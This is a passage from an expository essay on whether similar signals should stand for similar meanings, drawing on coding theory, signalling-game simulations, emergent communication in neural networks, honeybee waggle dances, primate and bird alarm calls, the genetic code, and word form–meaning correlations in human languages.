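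A Gray code does no better, with an average loss of 1.8, even though it numbers the states so that successive numerals differ in just one digit: 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Similar states always have similar numerals in this code, but the first and last numerals also differ in just one digit, and they stand for the two most distant states. Giving similar contents similar signals is therefore not enough for tolerance of noise, which requires similar signals to have similar contents.

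For other kinds of signal and noise, the best pairing can be very hard to find. Yao and Mow note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Polysemous codes* (2016) addresses a related problem in computer search, where similar items should get similar strings of bits. It reports that a method that keeps swapping two strings and accepts only improvements quickly gets stuck on a poor code, while one that sometimes accepts a worse code for a while does better.

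### The challenge from coding theory

A scrambled code can avoid errors altogether if the sender uses two signals for each state instead of one. Suppose the sender uses only signals 1, 4 and 7 from the row of eight. Noise can turn signal 1 into 2, signal 4 into 3 or 5, and signal 7 into 6 or 8, so the receiver can always tell which of the three the sender chose. Two of these signals in succession have nine possible combinations, which is enough for eight states. Any code that gives each state its own combination has a loss of zero, so it no longer matters whether similar signals stand for similar states. However, each message takes twice as many signals, and the receiver has to remember the first one until the second arrives.

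Claude Shannon's separation theorem of 1948 generalizes this idea. It divides communication into a first stage that compresses a long run of states into digits and a second that adds enough redundancy to protect those digits against noise. The second stage works the same way whatever the digits mean. For a wide range of sources and channels, the two stages together come as close as one likes to the best performance that any system could achieve. An arbitrary digital code can therefore be as good as an organized one, even when near misses do little harm.

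This seriously challenges the view that reliable communication requires organization. But the theorem puts no limit on the length of the blocks or the complexity of the machinery. The sender has to collect a whole block of states before sending anything, and the receiver usually has to wait for the end of the block. With ten states in a block, there are 8¹⁰ possible blocks, or just over a billion. Practical codes use rules instead of a list that long, but both sides still need memory and a good deal of computation.

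The alternative, which engineers call uncoded transmission, is to send the magnitude itself, scaled to suit the channel. Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003) explain in *To Code, or Not to Code* that this is optimal in some cases. Their best-known example is a magnitude that follows a bell curve, sent over a channel that adds bell-curve noise. Suppose the magnitude has a variance of 1, the signal has the same average power, and the noise has a variance of 0.1. Each signal can then convey at most ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.1) ≈ 1.73 bits. Describing the magnitude with an average squared error of D takes ½ log₂(1/D) bits. Setting the two equal gives D = 1/11, or about 0.09, the smallest error that a code of any length can achieve with one signal per magnitude.

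The uncoded system is very simple, yet it reaches the same limit, an average squared error of exactly 1/11. The sender transmits the magnitude, and the receiver multiplies the signal it receives by 10/11 to allow for the noise. Each magnitude needs only its own signal, so there is no delay.

Some optimal uncoded systems are not organized. The same paper gives the example of a fair coin toss sent over a channel that sometimes swaps heads and tails. There are only two signals, so similarity plays no role. Gastpar and colleagues also consider larger sets of equally likely states in which all errors are equally bad. Sending one signal per state is then optimal only if noise is equally likely to produce each wrong signal. Under such noise, any one-to-one pairing, scrambled or not, is as good as any other code, however long. If noise only changes a signal into a neighbouring one, as in the second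 row of the table, its effects are more predictable, and a long code can use this to get the error rate below 0.2.

Uncoded transmission therefore needs a match between the source, the noise and how much each error matters. The match is exact in the bell-curve example, but there is no general reason to expect one. Gastpar and colleagues remark that engineers often have to accept the source and the channel as given, but that evolution could shape both in nervous systems. They also prove, under some technical conditions, that if no system with one signal per state is optimal, no system that encodes states in blocks of finite length is optimal either. Under those conditions, a code can either reach the optimum without delay or only approach it as the delay grows.

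An animal needs a code that works well with little delay, and simple codes compare better under that constraint than they do in the long run. *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime* (2012) works through an example in which source and channel don't match, so that sending each symbol directly is worse than a good code in the long run. With blocks of fewer than 100 symbols, though, direct transmission comes very close to the theoretical limit, and up to about 700 symbols it still beats the performance the paper could guarantee for coded schemes. The symbols in such calculations need not be magnitudes, so the result supports simple, direct codes more than organized codes in particular.

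Direct transmission also helps when the sender doesn't know how noisy the channel will be. A digital code designed for one level of noise may fail completely when the noise is greater, whereas the error of the uncoded signal in the bell-curve example increases gradually. The same uncoded signal can also serve several receivers. If a second listener has noise with a variance of 0.2, its average squared error is 1/6, the best it could achieve even if the sender catered to it alone. The first listener's error is still 1/11. Gastpar and colleagues show that a system with separate compression and protection can't give both listeners these results at once. *Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2024), a review of the field, describes a similar benefit when the strength of a radio signal varies.

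### Games in which near misses pay

Philosophers and linguists have mostly approached similarity through a different change to Lewis's game. In the standard version, an act is either right or wrong. In a "sim-max" game, which Jäger (2007) introduced in *The evolution of convex categories*, a nearly right act still earns a payoff, which falls with the distance between the actual state and the state the act suits. Such games usually have many more states than signals, so the sender has to group states.

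With only two signals for the same eight states, no noise and squared-error loss, the best code uses one signal for states 1 to 4 and the other for states 5 to 8. The receiver aims at the middle of each group, 2.5 or 6.5, and the average loss is 1.25. If one signal instead stands for the odd states and the other for the even states, the receiver's best targets are 4 and 5, and the average loss rises to 5.

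The best groups form a Voronoi tessellation. Each of the receiver's acts suits some point best, and the sender assigns every state to the nearest of those points. In the example, the boundary lies at 4.5, halfway between 2.5 and 6.5. Such groups are convex, which means that any state between two members of a group also belongs to it. In *Voronoi Languages*, Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009) obtained convex categories for games with infinitely many states and a limited number of signals.

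Jäger also studied which codes would evolve if more successful strategies spread. He found that a population returns to its code after any small disturbance only if the sender's groups form a Voronoi tessellation around the receiver's acts. In *Evolving Perceptual Categories*, O'Connor notes, crediting Elliott Wagner, that populations in some of these games can also stay near codes that lack this property, although this seems less likely when there are many states. *The Evolution of Vagueness* (2015) uses the same kind of game to study how vague words such as "heap" might arise.

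These results explain why each signal stands for a group of similar states, but not why similar signals would stand for similar states. Suppose there are four signals for the eight states. The best code groups the states into 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, with an average loss of 0.25. The signals might be lamps of different brightness, but the model doesn't include how similar the lamps are. All 24 ways of assigning the lamps to the groups therefore have the same payoff, including those where the dimmest lamp stands for 7–8 and the next dimmest for 1–2.

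O'Connor adds that the similarity between states itself depends only on payoffs. Two states that are very different in other respects count as the same point if the same acts earn the same payoffs in both. O'Connor applies this to perception, treating the signal as a process inside an animal that starts with sensory input and ends in behaviour. Perceptual categories should then group things that call for the same response, whether or not they are alike in other ways. The task with odd and even states is an extreme case, because the best categories there are "odd" and "even".

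### Whether populations can find an organized code

A model of organized signals has to give the signals neighbours too. Zuidema and Westermann did this in simulations that repeatedly made a small random change to one agent's code and kept it if communication didn't get worse. Without noise, the agents settled on a shared code with one signal for each meaning. When noise mostly confused neighbouring signals, and there were thirty signals for ten meanings, the agents used signals that were far apart. Listeners gave each unused signal the same meaning as the nearest used one. This is similar to using only signals 1, 4 and 7 in the row of eight.

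In Zuidema and Westermann's model, similar signals came to stand for similar meanings only after they added a reward for near misses. With this reward, the best possible code has well-separated signals and gives similar meanings similar signals. But when 40 agents adjusted to one another in pairs, the final code was only slightly organized, with a correlation of around 0.2 between distances among signals and distances among meanings (1 would be a perfect match). Zuidema and Westermann explain that an irregular code needs many changes to become organized, and that organization adds less to success than distinct signals do. Organization emerged much more easily when they represented the codes differently in the computer, so the low correlation partly reflects how the simulated agents learned.

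Fontanari and Perlovsky (2007), in *Evolving Compositionality in Evolutionary Language Games*, found an even greater obstacle. They call a code "compositional" if it maps similar signals to similar meanings, as "organized" does here, and acknowledge that this differs from building meanings out of parts. In their model, 100 agents use ten signals for ten meanings, with both sets arranged in circles. The receiver mistakes a fifth of the signals for a neighbouring signal, and choosing a neighbour of the right meaning earns a quarter of the full reward. In an organized code, every mistaken signal leads to a neighbouring meaning, so the average payoff is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. In an arbitrary code, only two of the nine possible wrong meanings are neighbours of the right one, so the average is about 0.81.

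The organized code is better, but none of the 100 simulated populations reached it. After the agents agree on an arbitrary code, an agent with a better code does badly because nobody else understands it. In a version with more noise, Fontanari and Perlovsky also started some populations with a mixture of two codes, and the organized code won only if more than about two-fifths of the population started with it. When they allowed only one-to-one codes, the populations did somewhat better and evolved partly organized codes.

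Fully organized codes did evolve when the populations had to agree on one meaning at a time, as long as each new meaning was a neighbour of the last. If the agents already have a signal for meaning 1, they gain by giving meaning 2 a neighbouring signal, because they then still earn something when they confuse the two. This failed when the new meanings arrived in random order, because the second meaning might be far from the first, and the agents might give it a signal that a closer meaning would need later.

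This solution is plausible for some quantities, such as the distances animals cover as they gradually travel farther, but much less so for quantities that vary over their whole range from the start. A search may also be unnecessary if the first signals already vary with a bodily state such as tiredness. The models therefore show that organized codes have a modest advantage under noise, but not that these codes usually arise through selection for that advantage.

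Researchers have also trained artificial neural networks to play signalling games, mainly to find out whether organized messages help with new cases. They often measure organization by topographic similarity, which *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) defines as the rank correlation between distances among messages and distances among meanings. A positive value doesn't prove that the agents learned anything, since *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) reported that even untrained networks give similar objects somewhat similar messages. Recent results on new cases are mixed. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), groups of four senders developed messages with reusable parts in all 80 runs and got about 98% of unfamiliar cases right. A single sender with equally many possible messages developed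 such parts in only 35% of runs and got 87% right, although the number of senders may explain some of the difference. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) found that more regular languages generalized better early in training, but that the correlation vanished once the languages were regular enough to generalize reliably. The closest parallel to the bee dance is a study of number by Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026), *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, because number, like distance, varies along a single dimension. Their agents learned to communicate precisely about images of one to five dots, using either strings of symbols or simple sketches. When the agents saw more than five dots, they usually sent the message for five. They also had no systematic way to signal numbers within that range that had been left out of training, so the pressure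 to communicate had led them to learn messages for particular numbers but not a rule for forming new ones.

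## What studies of bee dances, alarm calls and the genetic code show

The networks that Mihai and colleagues trained learned a message for each number but no rule for forming new messages. Honeybees do seem to have such a rule. A forager that has found good flowers walks a short straight line across the vertical comb of the dark hive, shaking her body from side to side. She circles back and repeats the line, from once to more than a hundred times (Schürch and Couvillon 2013, *Too much noise on the dance floor*). Biologists call each straight line a waggle run, and they use the word "recruits" for bees that follow a dance and then fly out.

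On the comb, straight up stands for the direction of the sun. A run 40 degrees to the right of vertical means the food lies 40 degrees to the right of the sun. Egelhaaf and Lindemann (2025), in *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, report that the duration of a run increases roughly linearly with distance, from under 100 metres to over a kilometre, with a slope that varies between landscapes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Encoding and decoding of the information in the honeybee waggle dance*, found a slight curve instead. One waggle stood for about 60 metres when the feeder was some 400 metres away and about 80 metres when it was 2.3 kilometres away. At a constant 60 metres per waggle, the 29 or so waggles for the farthest feeder would have meant only about 1.7 kilometres.

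### How researchers tested the code

The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out the code of honeybee dances in the 1940s and shared a Nobel Prize in 1973. He trained a few foragers to visit a feeder, put out scented plates in other directions or at other distances, and counted the newcomers at each plate. Most newcomers arrived near the place the dances indicated.

J. B. S. Haldane and Helen Spurway used his counts in 1954 to measure how much recruits learn about direction. Mann (2018), in *Attribution of Information in Animal Interaction*, explains their method. It assumes that bees without a dance would fly off evenly in all directions, and that the directions of recruits follow a bell curve around the right one. If σ is the standard deviation of that curve in degrees, the information in bits is

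log₂(360/σ) − log₂√(2πe)

The directions taken by von Frisch's recruits had a standard deviation of 14.7 degrees. This gives about 2.5 bits, as much information as a signal that narrows the full circle to roughly a sixth.

These counts did not prove that recruits used the dance, because they might have found the plates by smell. Adrian Wenner and others argued in the 1960s that they did. To settle the question, researchers had to make the dance indicate a place where no dancer had been.

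In 1975 James Gould got dancing bees and their followers to measure the angle of the same dance from different reference directions. Bees that can see a bright lamp in the hive treat it as the sun and measure angles from it instead of from the vertical. Gould painted over the three small simple eyes on top of the dancers' heads, which made them less sensitive to light. The dancers ignored the lamp and kept using the vertical, while the unpainted followers read the dances relative to the lamp. Most recruits then turned up in the direction they had read from the dance, and Gould could shift that direction by moving the lamp.

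In 2001, Harald Esch and colleagues used a tunnel to make dancing bees mislead their recruits about distance. Bees judge how far they have flown by how much the scene moves past their eyes, and the walls of a narrow tunnel make it move very fast. Foragers that had fed in a short tunnel danced as if they had flown much farther, and their recruits searched outdoors at the exaggerated distance. Wong reported in *Scientific American* that Esch's team concluded that a dancer conveys only the direction and the total amount of image motion to expect on the way. Recruits will fly the right distance as long as they fly over the same ground as the dancer.

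Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, attached tiny transponders to bees recruited by the dance and tracked them by radar. Recruits leaving the hive flew more or less straight to the area of the feeder and then began to search. Recruits that the team had moved to a different starting point flew the same direction and distance from there and arrived where there was no food. Another team later built a robot whose dance indicated a location the experimenters chose, and bees that had followed the robot adjusted their flights to match.

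These findings bear on Shea's claim that organized signs cover new cases. Recruits go to places that neither they nor any dancer has visited, in whatever direction the angle indicates, although no experiment can show that a particular dance is new in the history of the species. Even with coarse steps of 10 degrees and 100 metres, a list would need 720 entries to cover every direction out to two kilometres. The tunnel experiment shows the weakness of a shared mechanism.

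Recruited bees don't always need the rule that links dances to locations. In *When do honeybee foragers rely on dances?*, Hasenjager, Leadbeater and Hoppitt trained two groups of bees from one hive to two scented feeders, then emptied one feeder and recorded which bees met inside the hive. Only dance-following, and not contacts that passed on the other feeder's smell or taste, predicted the order in which bees from the empty feeder found the other one. For bees that already knew a feeder and only had to learn that it was full again, touching a returning forager with the antennae mattered more than dances did. Hasenjager and colleagues also note that colonies deprived of the dance's directions often collect about as much food as before.

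### How far off a noisy dance sends a recruit

Single waggle runs can be very inaccurate. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, filmed the dances of 24 foragers and found that nearly all had at least one run that pointed more than 60 degrees away from the food. A bee that flew the right distance but 60 degrees off course would end up as far from the food as the hive is.

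The same team measured which way bees set off before landmarks could help them. They caught bees leaving the hive and released them into a two-metre tunnel that pointed up to 45 degrees away from the usual route, then filmed them as they came out. On average, both experienced foragers and new recruits turned towards the place where the food should have been. Individuals scattered widely, though, and some recruits were more than 90 degrees off. (Some of these may have lost interest in foraging, since the team counted every bee that flew through the tunnel sensibly.)

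The inaccuracy doesn't seem to come from poor navigation. Open Magazine's *Honey Bees Follow Personal Flight Routes With Incredible Precision, Study Finds* (2026) describes drone tracking at the University of Freiburg in which bees kept to personal routes that varied by only centimetres. Hadjitofi's team also found no link between how precisely a forager danced and how accurately she flew.

Recruited bees search more accurately than the scatter of the dances would suggest. Wang and colleagues plotted the spot that each waggle run indicated and compared these spots with radar tracks of recruits. For a feeder 387 metres from the hive, half of the indicated spots fell within an area of 16,280 square metres, while half of the recruits' search positions fell within 5,810 square metres. Circles of those areas would have radii of about 72 and 43 metres.

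Weidenmüller and Seeley (1999) considered whether imprecision is useful. Flowers usually grow in patches, and recruits given identical directions to a nearby patch would all crowd onto one spot. If imprecision serves to prevent this, dances for nearby food should be less precise in angle than dances for distant food, so that recruits spread over about the same area at either distance. The angles do become more precise with distance, but Wang and colleagues found that they don't improve enough to keep the area constant. Also, if recruits correct much of the scatter, it can't do much to spread them out.

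One condition for organization to protect against noise is that noise mostly turns signs into similar signs. Bee dances meet this condition because the waggle runs cluster around the right direction, although a few are far off.

The other condition is that near misses do little harm. Tautz's three-phase model, in *The “Language” of Honeybees* (2025), suggests why. The dance only sends a recruit to a broad search area, where she looks around and the scent of flowers or of other bees draws her to the target. According to Tautz, a recruit's first flight to the food can take up to 50 times as long as the dancer's own trip. The radar study is consistent with this model, since it used no scent and only three of several hundred recruits landed on a feeder. Roger Schürch, who studies individual differences in dancing, told *Discover* that the dance is probably "good enough". Tautz presents his model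 as a revision of von Frisch's, but in both models similar dances send bees to similar areas, which is the main point for organization.

But the direction of an error can matter as well as its size. Laura McHenry and Margaret Couvillon tagged every bee in their hives and worked out which dancer had recruited each newcomer at a feeder. Dances with longer runs, which made recruits overshoot, were more successful than dances that closely matched the recruit's own scale for distance, Virginia Tech reported in 2025. The researchers had expected close matches to work best. They suggest that a bee that flies too far passes the food twice, on the way out and on the way home. A model that penalizes errors equally in both directions, as the eight-state example did, would not capture this difference.

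### Averaging waggle runs and comparing dances

Recruits are most likely more precise than the dances because they average several runs. Tanner and Visscher (2008), in *Do honey bees average directions in the waggle dance*, showed that recruits' flight directions vary less than the directions in the dance, and that an average over several runs predicts them better than any single run, including the last. Wang and colleagues simulated this by averaging randomly drawn runs, and got most of the benefit from the first eight. Followers in their study attended 8.5 runs of a dance on average, though another study they cite found only 2.8. Averaging eight independent readings would ideally make the area eight times smaller, but the recruits' area was only 2.8 times smaller. However, a searching bee also has to fly around, which widens the area again, and the team could not film the dances that the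 tracked recruits had followed. Knowledge of the landscape may also have helped the recruits.

Averaging is a simple computation, and it works well because the code is organized. Suppose a follower counts 5, 6 and 8 waggles in three runs. The average is about 6.3, which at 60 metres a waggle means about 380 metres. In a scrambled code, 6.3 waggles would have no meaning. The follower could round down to 6 and use the distance assigned to that count, but if the right count was 7, she might end up anywhere in the range.

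Averaging runs doesn't give the relation between them any content, because the follower treats them as repeated readings of one location and the differences between them as noise. Comparing dances for different places would use the relation between them, but Shea holds that no bee does this, which is why he denies that dances are structural representations. The evidence so far supports him. In 11 trials with a rich and a poor feeder, the rich feeder's share of the recruits matched its share of the dance circuits, as would happen if each recruit followed whichever dancer she met without comparing dances.

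The better site still gets more recruits, because its foragers dance more. The dancers' success may also affect how much they dance. In August 2026, Ilana Curiel of the Israeli news site Ynet reported experiments in which bees danced more when their information had proved reliable, and less when nothing confirmed it.

Bees do relate a dance to what they already know. In an experiment that Randolf Menzel's group published in 2011, bees that had learned one feeding site followed dances for another, 30 or 60 degrees away as seen from the hive. Bees that preferred the old site had followed about 8 rounds of the dance when the sites were 30 degrees apart and 16 when they were 60 degrees apart, while bees that always flew to the new site had followed more than 20. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* treats this as a decision for or against the bee's own experience. Some bees also flew directly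 from one site to the other, a route they had never taken. This requires a bee to combine the location in the dance with the location in her memory, so the relation between those two representations does affect where she goes. Shea's claim still holds because only one of those representations is a dance. The bee's internal representations of the two locations might well count together as a structural representation.

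### A scale that bees partly learn

Shihao Dong, James Nieh and colleagues set up colonies of young bees that were all the same age, so none of them could follow an experienced dancer before dancing herself. According to UC San Diego's *Complex Learned Social Behavior Discovered in Bee’s ‘Waggle Dance’*, the bees' first dances were more disordered than those of bees in normal colonies, with larger errors in angle and incorrect signals for distance. The bees improved their angles as they practised and followed other dancers, but they signalled distance incorrectly for the rest of their lives.

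This complicates the view that the dance can't be a convention because a bee has no other rule to follow. Bees inherit the general form of the dance but seem to need other bees to learn the local scale. What they learn also fits Shea's picture of an organized system, since a young bee doesn't have to learn the meaning of each dance separately, and one wrong setting seems enough to make all her distances wrong.

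Even in normal colonies, each forager has her own scale for converting distance into waggle time, as *Dancing on the edge* (McHenry, Schürch and colleagues, 2025) describes. Two bees back from the same flowers may therefore perform runs of different lengths, and a follower has no obvious way to know which scale a dancer uses. Planer and Godfrey-Smith list the present dance as encoded, meaning that a precise rule governs its form. But because scales differ between bees and landscapes, the dance looks closer to their looser category of organized signs. A code needs a rule that the sender and receiver share, so it isn't enough for each bee to follow a precise rule of her own.

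### Do recruits consult a map?

According to von Frisch, a dance supplies a direction and a distance to fly. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, Menzel (2023) argues that the dance also calls up a place on a map that the bee has learned. Bees make flights to explore their surroundings before they start to forage or follow dances, and he thinks a bee that follows a dance expects to see certain landmarks at the place the dance indicates.

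Part of Menzel's evidence comes from bees that hadn't followed a dance. His group trained foragers to a feeder and then released them elsewhere within the area they had explored. The bees first flew the direction and distance they had learned, which took them to the wrong place, and searched there. About two thirds then flew straight home, and the rest flew home by way of the feeder, although they had never taken either route. In another experiment, the group anaesthetised bees for six hours, which slowed their internal clocks and made them misjudge directions from the sun. Their first flight went off course, but they got home as quickly as other bees. Menzel concludes that they used landmarks to correct their course. Critics replied that the bees might have matched the outline of the horizon, or reset their clocks within minutes. Menzel rejects both explanations, because the horizon was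 too flat for bees to make out and their clocks take days to readjust.

In a study reported in 2023, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on recruits by catching dance followers at the hive and releasing them at unexpected sites. A bee that has only a direction and a distance should fly that course from wherever she is released, as Riley's displaced recruits did, and then search around the point where it ends. These bees began in much the same way, but their later searching drifted towards the real location of the food.

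The radar study of 2025 found further signs that recruits use the landscape. When the feeder stood on a gravel road, recruits ended the straight first part of their flight early and spread their search along the road. When the researchers had moved the feeder two days earlier, recruits searched in two places, one of them near its previous position, perhaps because they remembered an earlier dance. The researchers admit that an inborn tendency to follow long features on the ground could explain the behaviour at the road.

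The detour experiment supports a simpler account, at least for the start of the flight. Bees turned towards the food within about a second of leaving the tunnel, with no landmark nearby to guide them. They could have kept track of their own movements and compared the result with the direction and distance in memory. Both accounts could be right about different parts of a flight.

If Menzel is right, the dance is still organized, because similar dances stand for places that are close together on the map. But the dance code would then explain less of the recruits' success. A bee that recognizes the right kind of place can correct an error left by the dance, and she could do so under a scrambled code too, as long as the error hadn't taken her too far away.

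### Vervet calls

The classic evidence for an unorganized system comes from wild vervet monkeys in Amboseli National Park, Kenya. For *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980), Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler hid a loudspeaker near the monkeys and played recorded alarm calls when no predator was around. The calls alone made the monkeys climb, look up or look down.

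In a companion paper, the same researchers varied the length and loudness of the recordings. This made little difference to the kind of response, which depended on the type of call. That result matters more for organization than the famous one, because listeners could in principle use differences in length and loudness, as in Planer and Godfrey-Smith's imaginary code for distance, but the monkeys' choice of escape didn't follow them.

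Infant vervets mistakenly gave leopard calls to various other mammals, eagle calls to many harmless birds and snake calls to snakelike objects. Each call covered a group of similar things, as in the games that reward near misses, although similarities between the calls carried no meaning.

Such broad categories let nominal systems deal with new cases. In a study published in 2019, Franziska Wegdell, Kurt Hammerschmidt and Julia Fischer flew a drone over green monkeys in Senegal, close relatives of the vervets. The monkeys gave calls that closely resembled the vervets' eagle alarm, and they soon learned to scan the sky when they heard a recording of the drone. They didn't need a new call for drones, because a drone was enough like an eagle. But they couldn't signal something in between two of their predators by giving a call in between the two alarms.

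Tabitha Price and colleagues, including Cheney and Seyfarth, later measured recordings of vervet alarm calls for *Vervets revisited* (2015). The call types differed statistically, but some overlapped a good deal, males and females produced different versions, and the monkeys gave some of the same calls during fights with other monkeys. Listeners probably use the situation to decide what an ambiguous call means. The overlap undermines the idea that nominal codes keep errors rare by using very different signs, but it doesn't make the system organized, because calls that sound similar don't necessarily have similar meanings.

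### Alarm calls that vary by degrees

Each meerkat alarm call combines both kinds of system. Marta Manser recorded the calls in the Kalahari and found in 2001 that they depended on the type of predator and the urgency of the danger. More urgent calls were noisier and less tonal, whichever predator was approaching. She found no comparable rule relating the sounds for one predator to the sounds for another. So the calls are organized with respect to urgency and, as far as anyone can tell, nominal with respect to predator type. This supports the suggestion to classify a code one property at a time.

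Manser, Matthew Bell and Lindsay Fletcher then played the calls to meerkats with no predator present. The meerkats reacted differently to alarms for aerial and ground predators. Their reactions to aerial alarms also differed between low, medium and high urgency, but urgency had a weaker effect for the other types of alarm. At least for aerial alarms, both senders and receivers use the scale, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith's definition requires.

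Black-capped chickadees, small North American songbirds, have a call that varies with the size of a perched predator. In *Allometry of Alarm Calls* (2005), Christopher Templeton, Erick Greene and Kate Davis describe presenting captive chickadees with 15 species of live predators. The chickadees ended their calls with more "dee" notes for small predators, which are agile enough to catch them, than for large, clumsy ones. When the researchers played back recordings of these calls, chickadees mobbed the loudspeaker more intensely after calls prompted by a pygmy owl than after calls prompted by a great horned owl.

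The evidence for a scale is stronger for callers than for listeners, because the 15 species covered a wide range of sizes. Listeners were tested on only two owls, and they could have responded the same way if they had learned a "small owl" call and a "large owl" call separately. The meerkat study is a better test because it had three levels of urgency, though three is still few. A decisive experiment would be to play a call halfway between two familiar ones and see whether the listeners' response is also about halfway between.

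In both species, the graded part of the call corresponds to a graded response, such as how hard to mob a predator. Organization should help with responses of this kind.

### The genetic code as a test of error tolerance

Researchers can compare the genetic code, a natural code, with a huge number of scrambled ones. Cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, and a gene specifies their order in triplets of chemical bases. There are four bases, written U, C, A and G in the RNA copy, so there are 64 possible triplets. Three of them mark the end of a protein, and the other 61 each stand for one amino acid, so most amino acids have several triplets.

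Errors in copying or reading usually change one base. Each of the three bases in a triplet can change to any of three others, so there are 9 possible errors per triplet and 549 across the 61 triplets that stand for amino acids. Many do no harm to the protein. Of the 183 errors in the third base, 126 leave the amino acid the same. Others replace an amino acid with a similar one. For instance, every triplet with U in the middle stands for an amino acid that tends to avoid water, so an error in the first or third base either leaves the amino acid the same or replaces it with another that tends to avoid water.

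Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst measured how unusual this is in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million* (1998). They kept the natural groups of triplets that share a meaning but randomly shuffled the 20 amino acids among the groups. For each of a million such codes, they calculated the mean squared change that single-base errors would cause in an amino acid's "polar requirement", a measure of how it behaves towards water. This average is the same kind of loss as in the example of the eight signals.

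When all errors counted equally, about one random code in 10,000 did better than the natural one. But some bases replace each other more often than others, and cells misread some positions in a triplet more often than others. When Freeland and Hurst weighted the errors accordingly, only one of the million random codes beat the natural code. This difference is evidence that the code protects best against the most common errors.

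The natural code can be one in a million without being the best possible. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to assign the amino acids to the groups of codons. If one in a million of these is better than the natural code, around two trillion codes are better. This proportion also depends on using polar requirement as the measure of similarity. With some other chemical properties, the natural code stands out much less.

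The genetic code is organized in the sense that similar triplets have similar meanings, but it has no single mechanism like the one Shea ascribes to bees. Small adaptor molecules match triplets to amino acids, and separate enzymes, typically one for each amino acid, load the adaptors. The cell in effect uses a list, and a change to one adaptor can change one entry without affecting the rest. This has happened in human mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy, where the triplet UGA stands for an amino acid instead of the stop signal it is in the standard code. By Shea's definition, the code may therefore not count as organized. Yet it tolerates errors very well, so a code can have that advantage without the savings in machinery or the ability to cover new signs.

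Natural selection may have arranged the code this way because it limits the damage from errors, but J. Tze-Fei Wong proposed a different origin in 1975. Early cells may have used only a few amino acids and then evolved the ability to make new ones from them. If each new amino acid took over some of the triplets of the one it was made from, related amino acids would have ended up with similar triplets, whether or not that helped the cell. Steven Massey showed in 2008 that such a process can produce a good deal of error tolerance without selection for it. In his simulations, the gene for an adaptor is duplicated, and the adaptor made from the spare copy starts to carry a similar amino acid.

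Freeland, Hurst and two colleagues had tried to answer this kind of objection in 2000 by comparing the natural code only with codes that could have arisen through such a history. The natural code was still the best or close to it. But this time they measured similarity by how often one amino acid replaces another in real proteins. Massimo Di Giulio objected that those replacements partly reflect the code itself, since amino acids with neighbouring triplets replace each other more easily. How much selection shaped the code is therefore still disputed.

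The historical account closely resembles the simulations in which Fontanari and Perlovsky's agents added one meaning at a time. Those agents benefited from giving each new meaning a neighbouring signal, whereas in Massey's model a new amino acid gets a neighbouring triplet simply because its adaptor is a modified copy of an old one. If he is right, the code does reduce the harm from errors, but that benefit isn't the main reason it is organized.

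## What studies of human language show

Cells use only 64 triplets, but people know tens of thousands of words and can combine them into any number of sentences. Words are mostly unorganized. For example, the names "Pam" and "Sam" are similar, but the people they name need not be. Sentences such as "Layla runs" and "Layla sleeps" are organized through the words they share, since both describe something Layla does.

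### How sentences cover new cases

A bee can follow a dance that is new to her because waggles form a scale, but verbs don't form one. No verb lies halfway between "runs" and "sleeps", and knowing what one means doesn't help with the other. Yet anybody who knows the words can understand "Zadie sleeps" on first hearing. The listener only has to remember what each word means and apply the rule that the verb describes whoever is named. Someone who knows a thousand names and a thousand verbs can use this one rule to understand a million sentences.

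Sentences therefore get their organization from unorganized parts. Composition only recombines existing words, so if Layla does something for which there is no verb, somebody has to coin one or describe it in a roundabout way. The bee dance, by contrast, already has a sign for every distance in its range. People can still give any distance to the metre by composing numerals. But "seven" sounds more like "eleven" than like "eight", and a small mishearing can cause a large error, as when somebody hears "fifteen" as "fifty".

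### Do similar words have similar meanings?

Researchers can measure how organized a vocabulary is by comparing its real pairing of forms and meanings with random pairings, as Freeland and Hurst did with the genetic code. Monaghan, Shillcock and colleagues, in *How arbitrary is language?* (2014), did this for 5,138 one-syllable English words. They mainly measured how different two words sound by counting the phonetic features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, that have to change to turn one word into the other. Because words with similar meanings tend to appear near the same words, they measured meaning by counting how often each of 446 other words occurred within three words of the target in a large collection of British texts.

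Across about 13 million pairs of English words, those that sounded more alike tended to be closer in meaning, more than chance would explain. But sound accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in meaning. The pattern didn't depend on endings such as the plural "-s", or on words with a common ancestor, like "gleam" and "glimmer". With both removed, only one of 10,000 random pairings matched sound to meaning better than real English does. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the match is still weak, since a vocabulary this large can reveal even a very faint pattern.

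Dautriche, Mahowald and colleagues extended the test to 100 languages in *Wordform Similarity Increases With Semantic Similarity* (2016). They compared the spelling of words of equal length among the 5,000 most frequent word forms in each language's Wikipedia. For four-letter words, the correlation between distance in spelling and distance in meaning was positive in every language and significant in 94, but it averaged only 0.04, which accounts for 0.16% of the variation. The correlation reached about 0.2 even for Zuidema and Westermann's simulated agents, whose codes were only slightly organized.

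Grammatical endings may explain part of the correlation, since the team could remove words with such endings in only four of the languages (Dutch, English, French and German). In those four, the correlation was still about 0.04, and about 0.02 among words of one syllable.

A word can also be non-arbitrary because it resembles what it stands for, as "woof" resembles a bark. Organization is a separate property that concerns how words are related to one another. Resemblance between words and what they stand for is weak in basic vocabulary. Across languages, knowing which of 100 basic concepts a word stands for removes about 0.3% of the uncertainty about its form, though 26 of the concepts show a detectable pattern, such as an "l" sound in words for "tongue".

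### Sounds that mark nouns and verbs

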